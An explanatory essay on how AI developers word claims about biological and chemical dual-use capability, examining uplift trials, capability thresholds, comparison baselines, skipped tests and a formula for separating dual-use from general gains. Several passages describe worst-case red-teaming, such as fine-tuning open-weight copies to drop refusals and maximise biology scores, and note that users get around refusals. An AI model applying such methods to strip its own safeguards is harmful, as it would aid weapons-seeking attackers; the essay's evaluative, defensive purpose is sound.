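# How AI developers describe changes in biological and chemical dual-use capability: claims such as "no appreciable lift", their evidence and their revision

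## What developers publish about biological and chemical capability

AI developers usually publish an assessment of how far each new model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Language models learn virology and organic chemistry from their general training text, and developers count this kind of misuse among the worst outcomes they plan for. By July 2025 every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In much of the published assessment, the developer reports whether the new model could do more harm than something that already exists.

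Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is a typical example. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company wrote that the model "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities" and that it remains behind Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model with restricted access, in biology research and offensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's post implies that the company considers at least one existing model better than Opus 5 at biology research. But the post also reports that Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all of the company's life-science evaluations, including by 10.2 percentage points on an internal organic chemistry benchmark. Being weaker than another model at biology research also does not mean that Opus 5 would be of little use to someone with bad intentions.

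"No appreciable lift" is a label for this family of statements, not a known quotation from a developer. Web searches in December 2026 for "no appreciable lift", "appreciable lift" and "appreciable uplift" found no developer document containing any of these phrases. Such a document may still exist, because the searches left out news archives and search engines do not reliably match exact wording.

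### Dual-use capability and uplift

A dual-use capability is an ability that is useful for legitimate science but could also help someone make weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Knowledge of the toxin is useful to both doctors and poisoners. Work on live vaccines is also dual-use, because making one requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

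*OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) also quotes OpenAI as saying that abilities such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments drive scientific progress but could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. Because the same abilities have both uses, a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous ones and keep the rest.

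Uplift, or lift, is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with a stated alternative. The term has no definite meaning unless the alternative is specified, and developers do not always choose the same one. In its August 2026 post on safeguards, Anthropic described significant uplift as giving someone capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A year earlier, it had measured uplift against the internet because it considered the internet the easiest alternative to reach.

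In one experiment behind that earlier post, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic's small 2024 trial in a real laboratory, with eight people and basic protocols, found no evidence of uplift, and even the internet-only group did surprisingly well. Both trials compared Claude with the internet, but they used different models and tasks in very different settings, so neither gives a general figure for Claude's uplift. The laboratory trial also had too few participants to rule out much.

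### The documents in which the claims appear

Most people see these claims in a release post, the short public announcement of a new model. Its main audience is customers, and journalists quote from it. In the Opus 5 post, the sentence about dual-use capabilities comes after benchmark charts, prices and more than twenty customer endorsements.

Alongside the post, developers publish a system card, which some call a model card. This is a longer technical document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and its likely readers are safety researchers, outside evaluators and officials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, about a dozen of them on chemical and biological tests. OpenAI sometimes publishes an intermediate document as well. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, it published a safety overview that lists the main findings as numbered points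 and refers the reader to the full card for the rest. Cards can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) lists additions to the Astra card dated 22 and 29 September, so citations of a card should include the version's date.

A risk report assesses the danger from all of a developer's models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, the board and an oversight trust receive it, and at least 200 employees see a version without redactions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders sometimes review parts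 of these reports. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February 2026 report's section on automated research, which is separate from biology.

A developer's safety framework sets out its rules and defines the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Staff use these documents to decide on releases, and policymakers read them to see what a company has promised.

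At the Opus 5 launch, Anthropic reduced a long finding to one sentence. In the body of the card, the company reports that Opus 5 made significant gains over Opus 4.8 on automated chemical and biological tests and scored level with Mythos 5, or slightly better. It still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model because of additional evidence from longer research tasks. The executive summary states that Opus 5 does not exceed Mythos 5's risk in this field but omits the near tie in the scores. The release post restates the conclusion as a claim about "the frontier". Each version is a defensible summary of the one before it, but a customer who reads only the post will not learn that Opus 5 at least matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests.

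These comparisons also partly determine how much further evidence the developer gathers. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed. In the Opus 5 card, the company says it may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the capability frontier.

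### Thresholds, comparisons and decisions to release

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a safety framework, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models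 of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as newer models become ordinary. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's thresholds are High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) paraphrases High as meaning that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical as meaning that a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the full engineering cycle without a human. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The February 2025 version of its framework, since revised, describes the level for this field as a model that could significantly help a person with few resources carry out dual-use scientific protocols, and so substantially raise that person's ability to cause mass casualties.

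Anthropic and OpenAI each define two capability levels, the lower covering novices and known weapons and the higher covering novel weapons. The higher levels differ in who would be using the model. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that lacks a specialist, whereas OpenAI's Critical concerns someone who is already an expert, or a model acting without a person. Both companies also speak of "treating" a model as having reached the lower level, which indicates precaution. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, but it applies the safeguards anyway.

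Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is high enough that a model can fall below it and still be of real help to dangerous people, so a below-threshold result does not establish that a model is safe to release or no better than earlier ones. In 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below CB-2, though the model is clearly better than its predecessor. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

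A claim of no new risk can also be mistaken for a claim of low capability. In August 2026 OpenAI updated two ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and designated them High in biology and chemistry, as it had the July versions. Each scored above OpenAI's indicative level on three of the four tests for that threshold. If OpenAI had said that the update brought no new biological risk, that might have been true, but the company already treats these models as able to help novices with known threats.

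OpenAI released both models, and the launch gave even free users a new default model. Its rules allowed this because release decisions depend on the model together with its safeguards, which OpenAI judged sufficient. Under its own policy, Anthropic also considers benefits when deciding on a release, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

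### What a model can do and what a user can get from it

A developer can measure a model's ability with its safeguards off, or what an ordinary customer can extract from it with the safeguards on. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. OpenAI runs capability tests at the maximum reasoning effort, but tests the safety of ordinary answers at the lowest setting in use, because most people use the product that way. It also warns that capability results are a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could draw out more. Results without safeguards matter even for a well-protected product, because determined users find ways around refusals and anyone who stole the model could remove them.

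Anthropic sells Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate products but describes them as the same underlying model, and it has kept this arrangement for their successors. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A claim about the underlying model's biological capability therefore applies to both products, but a claim about what a customer can do with it applies to only one.

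A developer can change which questions a model answers for users without changing the model's capability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with automatic classifiers that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifiers, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The change mostly benefits people with health or classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

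Releasing a model can widen access to biological help even if the model is behind the frontier. In July, Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the weaker model that answered Fable 5's blocked biology requests. In the release post, Anthropic also called Opus 5 its most capable generally available model for scientific research, because its safeguards were similar to Opus 4.8's and much less restrictive in biology than Fable 5's. Ordinary customers could therefore get more biological help from the day of the release, although Anthropic reported no advance in the frontier of dual-use capability that day.

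### The parts of a comparative claim

A complete comparative claim names the new model and what the developer compared it with. It also names the task, because a model may help with a written plan but not with laboratory work. It identifies the kind of user, since an answer that helps a student a great deal may not help a virologist at all, and it gives the access conditions, especially whether safeguards were on. Finally, it states how large a difference counts. OpenAI's August update partly does this for a test of disallowed content, where it defines "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference", but a small test can miss a large difference.

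The table sets the 2025 planning trial beside the bare phrase.

| Part of the claim | Anthropic's 2025 planning trial | "No appreciable lift" |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4 | Usually clear from the document |
| Comparison | Basic internet resources | Unstated |
| Task | A written acquisition plan, in up to two days | Unstated |
| Kind of user | "Participants", with no background given | Unstated |
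| Access conditions | Safeguards removed | Unstated |
| Size that counts | "Much higher" scores, with no minimum stated | "Appreciable", with no figure |

The trial's description has gaps too, but it gives enough detail for a critic to argue that the task was too short or that internet access was too weak a comparison. The phrase "no appreciable lift" alone doesn't specify a task or a comparison. One developer could truthfully use it for a model that adds little to a web search, and another for a model that adds a great deal to a web search but no more than the company's previous product did.

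## Which model or tool the new model is compared with

Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, support at least three different conclusions, depending on what it is compared with. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all of the company's general tests, but was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model. On a test of practical virology questions, it scored 47 per cent, while human virologists averaged 22 per cent. In the system card, Anthropic based its conclusion on the comparison with Mythos Preview and wrote that the new model "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model". A comparison with Opus 4.7 or the virologists would have supported a much less reassuring conclusion.

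### Earlier models from the same developer

Comparing a new model with its predecessor shows what changes when one replaces the other. The comparison can be fairly precise because the developer owns both models and can switch off their safeguards and give them the same tests. But it leaves out the predecessor's own level of capability, which may already be high.

In its August 2026 update, OpenAI wrote that the new ChatGPT models warrant "the same Preparedness Framework designations" as the July versions. Each designation covers a wide range of ability, so successive models could improve a good deal within High without reaching Critical, and OpenAI could truthfully repeat the sentence for each one.

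Readers can't easily combine such comparisons across several releases, because developers revise their tests. OpenAI uses a biology test called ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR (2025) asked for extra checks on it during a review, and reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models, so scores from before and after the fix may not match.

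Some comparisons with a predecessor cover how a model answers users rather than its capability. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a 2026 model card, Google DeepMind reports that the model "performs similarly to Gemini 3.6 Flash across both safety and tone". This comparison includes how often the model refuses without good reason, but it does not measure how much the model could help someone trying to make a weapon.

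Anthropic more often compares the new model with its strongest one. If the new model is weaker, the company's existing analysis of the stronger model should cover the worst the new one can do. This comparison leaves out who can use each model. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public, and it called Opus 4.8 its "most capable general-access model to date". For ordinary customers, the relevant comparison was with Opus 4.7, and Anthropic expected the biological and chemical risks of Opus 4.8 without safeguards to "match or exceed" those of Opus 4.7.

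A month later Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, from its cheaper product line, and wrote that it "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the Opus and Mythos models. In the same card, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its assessment for novel weapons. So roughly the same level of biological ability became available at a lower price, a change that a claim about the frontier doesn't reflect.

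xAI, which makes the Grok models, made a similar comparison in 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the new model, a quicker and cheaper one, "approaches but remains below the dual-use capabilities of Grok 4". In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated a month earlier, it had said that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". Being slightly behind Grok 4 was therefore no sign of a weak model. The results table for Grok 4 Fast has scores such as 54.5 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but no column for Grok 4. A reader who wants to check the claim has to look up the other card.

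### Other companies' models and models anyone can download

Developers have reason to compare a new model with rivals' models, because a malicious user turned away by one company could go to another whose model is just as capable. But a developer usually has to test a rival's closed model as a customer, with the safeguards on, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than lack of ability. The three companies did not base any conclusion on a rival's closed model in their biological assessments of Opus 4.8, the August GPT-5.6 models and Grok 4 Fast.

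Open-weight models are easier to compare. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run or alter them. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so the models' abilities remain permanently available to attackers.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025, is the main early example of this comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous the larger model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They trained private copies to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible in biology, then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three downloadable Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

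On OpenAI's own biology tests, the specially trained copy of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On these, the copy scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

The same copy was generally the strongest of the downloadable models, mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. It led clearly only on TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. When the team tested gpt-oss as released, without web browsing, another downloadable model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

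Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier". In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether the release would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models", and on its website it reported that "the answer is no". That answer is consistent with Wallace and colleagues' conclusion but omits the possible marginal increase.

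The team gave special training to gpt-oss but not to the other companies' models, so it underestimated how dangerous those models could be and exaggerated any lead that gpt-oss had. This makes the reassuring conclusion easier to trust. Other limits could have hidden a real advance. Some results had margins of error several points wide, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The team also relied on test scores alone, although a model that is easier to run or adapt could be more dangerous than one with the same scores.

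OpenAI used o3 as an upper reference because it had judged o3 to be below the High capability level. But o3 was close to that level. METR, which reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but it did not share or publish them.

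OpenAI now treats even its everyday ChatGPT models as High in biology, and gpt-oss, previously the model under test, has since become part of a baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that the company's downloadable programming model poses no "additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". Meta used gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick to represent that ecosystem. Code World Model had the lowest score of the four on eight of the nine chemical and biological results in Meta's tables.

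Meta assumed a less capable attacker than OpenAI had. Its team did no adversarial training because it thought a malicious user would probably not be an expert in developing language models, though it said it intended to explore such training in future. Unlike OpenAI's similar-sounding claim, Meta's doesn't cover what a well-funded specialist could do with the model.

### The internet, specialised software and human experts

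An experiment that gives one group only the internet, like Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, measures what a model adds for a person who would otherwise have no AI. It can't show whether that person would have done as well with a free chatbot. An internet-only condition is also getting harder to define, because search engines now include AI-written answers in their results.

Developers sometimes compare a model with scientific software. For one design test, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's DNA sequences with those from the program Ledidi. The company reasoned that Ledidi is a simple tool that anyone can get, so it took a win rate of 90 per cent as the sign of a possible change in risk. Sol fell short of that rate. Anthropic makes a similar comparison with ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins. In a test of predicting how virus shells assemble, every Anthropic model from Opus 4.6 onwards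 beat a basic use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone. These comparisons show whether a general model adds anything to tools that specialists already have. They are weak evidence about people who couldn't operate the tools, who might gain a lot from a chatbot that only equals Ledidi.

Human experts are a more intuitive baseline than another model, and their scores don't rise with each model release. OpenAI's reference scores come from 36 virologists, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. On ProtocolQA, Sol scored about 44 per cent, below the experts' 80th percentile of 54 per cent. However, these panels are small, and answering a written question about a failed experiment is different from making the experiment work.

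The developer also has to choose which level of expert performance to compare the model with. On SecureBio's virology test, Anthropic counts a model's ability as notable once it reaches the experts' average score of 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's threshold is 31 per cent, its estimate of the experts' 80th percentile. A model that scored 27 per cent would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

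Comparing models only with each other doesn't show how they perform relative to human experts. On the text questions of that test, Meta measured Code World Model at 23.8 per cent, human experts at 22 and gpt-oss-120b at 40.7. By this measure, Code World Model added nothing to what existing models could do, but it was about as good as the experts, and gpt-oss-120b scored nearly twice as high as they did.

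### The wording side by side

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk against Google DeepMind's own critical capability levels and, separately, its "tracked" levels. The same part of the report also covers further automated tests and outside testing. Google released a newer model two weeks later. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities", a description that does not mention biology.

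DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of downloadable models, had published no biological or chemical tests for its R1 model by the middle of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven companies in a table that lists "None" for R1 and more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek may have tested R1 privately, and it may have published results for later models. OpenAI, a competitor, published biological test scores for a version of R1 in 2025 because it needed them for the gpt-oss study.

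| Developer and model | Wording | Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model" | Mythos Preview | Automated tests |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | "does not advance our capability frontier" | Opus and Mythos models | Automated tests |
| Wallace and colleagues (OpenAI), gpt-oss | "does not substantially advance the frontier" | Three downloadable models, and o3 | Automated tests, including on adversarially trained copies |
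| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 August update | "the same Preparedness Framework designations" | July versions | Automated tests, set against expert scores and a free design tool |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | "CCL Assessment" (a section heading) | Google's critical capability levels | Assessment against the levels, automated tests, outside testing |
| Meta, Code World Model | no "additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" | Three downloadable models | Automated tests with margins of error, some expert scores |
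| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | "approaches but remains below the dual-use capabilities of Grok 4" | Grok 4 | Benchmark scores for the new model only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | "None" (Future of Life Institute's entry) | None | None published by July 2025 |

None of these phrases includes a threshold for how large a difference must be to count. "Frontier" also has different meanings in different rows. Anthropic uses it for the best of its own models, including one that the public could not use, while in the gpt-oss study it means the best models that anyone could download.

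### Why small gains can add up

There is a good argument for judging a model by what it adds to existing ones. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one protects hardly anybody and deprives scientists of something useful. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer has little control over an open-weight model once it is released.

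The problem is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The highest score among downloadable models can rise but not fall, because nobody can withdraw released weights. For example, on BioLP-Bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Meta's Code World Model scored 17.7 per cent, above Llama 4 Maverick at 15.9 and Qwen3-Coder at 12.5 but below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 25. Without gpt-oss-120b in the comparison, Meta's model would have come first on that test, though by less than the margin of error.

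Suppose a developer calls any gain under 5 points "not appreciable" and compares each model with the one before. If eight releases in a row each gain 4 points, the developer can truthfully report no appreciable gain every time, although the score rises by 32 points in total. That is more than the 25-point gap between Opus 4.8 and the average virologist. If the developer had compared every release with the original model, the second release would already have shown an appreciable gain of 8 points.

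The total is the same if eight different companies make the eight releases, but then no single company is responsible for it. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements", and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

A comparative claim avoids this weakness if it says the new model is no better than the strongest existing one. If such claims are true, the maximum capability stays the same however many models the company releases. Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it said that the relevant capabilities of Opus 4.8 "are not stronger" than those of Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 did not raise the maximum if the tests are right. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss allowed for a small increase. One such increase may be harmless, but a policy of accepting them sets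 no limit on the total.

### A fixed reference point and what it costs

The remedy is to use a fixed reference, as Anthropic does by tying its CB-2 threshold to the AI models of 2023. The Opus 4.8 card also describes measuring uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, and gives 2023 models as the example. With a fixed reference, the eight small gains would all count towards the same total.

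A fixed reference becomes harder to use as it ages. To compare a new model directly with the tools of 2023, a developer would need to keep old models running, or find capable people and restrict them to old tools. Scientists who have worked with newer models for three years can't forget what they learned from them. The result is also less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. An attacker in 2026 can download the models of 2026, so a comparison with 2023 overstates what the developer would prevent by withholding its own.

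An older measure can also become less useful for telling new models apart. For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic had scores from 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. By the time of Opus 4.8, it had found two other ways of scoring the task that distinguished better between its recent models, and it added them to the card. It had no human results for the new measures, so only the old scores, which it kept in the card, allow the models to be compared with people.

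### How the comparison decides the testing

Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological evaluations on Opus 4.8 because the model was not more capable than Mythos Preview. It ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. It made the same decision for Sonnet 5.

No specialist examined Opus 4.8 for chemical weapons risk. Anthropic relied instead on chemists who had earlier red-teamed Mythos Preview. They found that Mythos Preview was good at pulling together information from the literature, which would save an attacker time, but was prone to occasional errors and sloppy reasoning that would lead to failure. Opus 4.8 did no better overall than Mythos Preview on the automated biology tests or on an organic chemistry test, so Anthropic considered its chemical risk to be "bounded by these prior findings".

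Concentrating expert sessions and human trials on the strongest model is a reasonable way to save effort. These tests are slow and expensive, and a company with a limited number of specialists will learn more by having them test its strongest model. If that model fails at something, a weaker one will usually fail too.

But the inference assumes that models rank in the same order on every skill that matters, and Anthropic's own results don't always fit that assumption. On the RNA task, Opus 4.8 was worse at designing sequences than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but better than all of Anthropic's other models at predicting how a full set of sequences would perform. The chemists criticized Mythos Preview mainly for careless mistakes rather than gaps in knowledge. A model with slightly less knowledge of chemistry that made fewer such mistakes might be more useful to an attacker, and neither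 the biology tests nor one organic chemistry benchmark would necessarily show this difference.

Anthropic also had to explain two results in which Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview. On the DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test, the automatic grader passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic believes the grader wrongly marked down a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says it doesn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds.

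The other result was the RNA prediction score, 0.786 for Opus 4.8 against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic added an analysis of only the top-ranked sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. It argued that a real project would develop only those top candidates. That is sensible, but a measure introduced to interpret an awkward score is weaker evidence than one the developer chose beforehand. Anthropic left out human testing, which could have provided an independent check, because of the comparison with Mythos Preview.

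OpenAI skipped a test in August 2026 for a different reason. It uses three tests as indicators for the Critical designation, and the majority result decides. The updated models scored below the threshold on two of them, so the third could not change the outcome and OpenAI did not run it. The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on the third test, against a threshold of 0.600. Without a new score, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update moved the model closer to that threshold.

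Developers can also omit tests for several models in a row. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic repeated the conclusion it had reached on novel weapons for Mythos Preview, which had been through red-teaming and uplift trials. It reached the same conclusion for Sonnet 5 after finding that model's capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.8. If the human testers had misjudged Mythos Preview, the error would have carried over to both later models, which no human tester had examined for these risks.

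## Telling dual-use gains from general capability gains

When biology scores rise from one release to the next, a developer can often explain the rise by saying that the model has improved at everything. This is plausible because vaccine and weapons projects require much the same skills from a language model, such as reading papers, analysing data, writing code and following a plan over many steps. But this only explains why dual-use capability rose, and a hurried reader may think it means that dual-use capability didn't rise.

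OpenAI built ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, by combining an existing research tool with an existing browser tool and adding a terminal for running code and access to outside files, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. None of these parts is specific to biology, but OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry. About eighteen months earlier, the company's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had reported that GPT-4 gave experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in a general-purpose family, including the cheapest, as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

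Developers also train and test for these shared skills openly, because scientists want them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that handles these better will help a hospital laboratory and anyone else whose experiment has failed, whatever the experiment is for.

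### Three claims and a simple formula

When a new model beats its predecessor on general tests, the developer might try to reassure readers about biology by claiming that dual-use capability did not rise, that it rose no more than general capability, or that it rose only because general capability did. Only the first claim would mean that the new model is no more useful to an attacker than the old one.

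A simple formula helps to keep these claims apart:

D = a + bG + e

The equation D = a + bG + e relates a model's score on a dual-use test, D, to its score on general tests, G. Here a is a constant, b is the number of points D usually gains for each point of G, and e is the part of the dual-use score that general capability does not account for. A developer could estimate a and b by fitting a line to the scores of its earlier models. Between two models the constant cancels out, so the change in D equals b times the change in G, plus any change in e.

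In a hypothetical case, b is 0.8 and the new model gains 10 points on the general tests, so the formula predicts a gain of 8 points on the dual-use test. The table gives five results that the developer might measure.

| Measured change in D | Excess over the predicted 8 | Did dual-use capability rise? | Did it rise more than predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | No | No |
| 5 | −3 | Yes | No |
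| 8 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 9 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | +4 | Yes | Yes |

If a model's measured biological capability rises by the 8 points expected from its general capability gains, a developer would be correct to write "no disproportionate increase in biological capability", but an attacker would still have a better tool than before.

A rise of 9 points is ambiguous because it is more than the 8 points that the past relationship predicts but less than the 10-point gain in G. The comparison with the prediction is better, since points on two different tests are not the same unit, but it depends on a good estimate of b. If the earlier models are consistent with any b from 0.6 to 1.0, the prediction could be anywhere from 6 to 10 points, and neither 8 nor 9 would be clear evidence of an excess.

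The claim about cause is harder to support. An excess of zero could mean that general capability caused the whole change in D, but the developer might also have added biology data that raised D by 4 points and made an unrelated change that lowered it by 4. To find out, the developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the biology data, and compare the two versions. That is very expensive for a whole frontier model, though much cheaper for a late stage of training.

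Knowing what caused a gain in dual-use capability helps the developer decide how to respond, though the cause makes no difference to an attacker. If extra biology training produced the gain, the developer can change the training. If better reasoning produced it, the developer could avoid the gain only by giving up the better reasoning, so in practice it will rely on safeguards instead.

### Where the formula breaks down

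The formula assumes a straight line, but test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once a model has nearly solved a general test, G can barely rise even if the model's real ability is still growing, so any further rise in D looks like an excess. A dual-use test near its maximum has the opposite problem and hides a real gain.

Success on a long project doesn't rise in a straight line with success on single steps either. If a ten-step project fails whenever any step fails, a 90 per cent chance of success at each step gives about a 35 per cent chance of finishing, and a 95 per cent chance at each step gives about 60 per cent. A 5-point gain on a test of single steps can therefore correspond to a 25-point gain in the chance of finishing, and the formula would not capture this if D measured only single steps.

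The tests can also overlap. If the general tests include biology questions, extra biology training will raise both G and D, and some of its effect will be counted as general progress. The developer can reduce this by leaving science questions out of G, but reasoning and planning belong in both measures. For its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI ran an exploratory test called EUREKA-Bench, in which a model develops new methods for computational biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rationale that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The test is reasonable, but a score for scientific creativity could go into D or G with about equal justification.

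### How closely biology scores follow general scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests track general capability. The title is their word for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They used each model's value on that combination as its capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the benchmark results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test.

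Scores on two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations with capability of about 62 and 79 per cent. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68 per cent with one another, so the preference tests measured much the same thing as the general ones. On tests of weaponization risk, however, safety scores got worse as capability rose, which means that b in the formula was positive.

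This is good evidence that the two rise together across a wide range of models, but weaker evidence about two neighbouring releases. The models in the study ranged from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is many times larger, and almost any skill will improve over such a range. Ren and colleagues also counted MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, among their general benchmarks, so their capability score already included some biology. And they compared rankings, which give no value for b.

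Even when D and G are strongly correlated, e can be large. If their ordinary correlation is 0.8, G leaves 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, of the variance in D unexplained. The typical size of e is the square root of that, or 60 per cent of the standard deviation of D. So if dual-use scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, a typical e is 9 points, which is more than the predicted rise in the invented example.

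Results from 2026 are consistent with this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rising from late 2023 to late 2026 as new general models came out. GPT-6.2 Astra's own results were mixed. It scored about 61 per cent on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse on a molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge.

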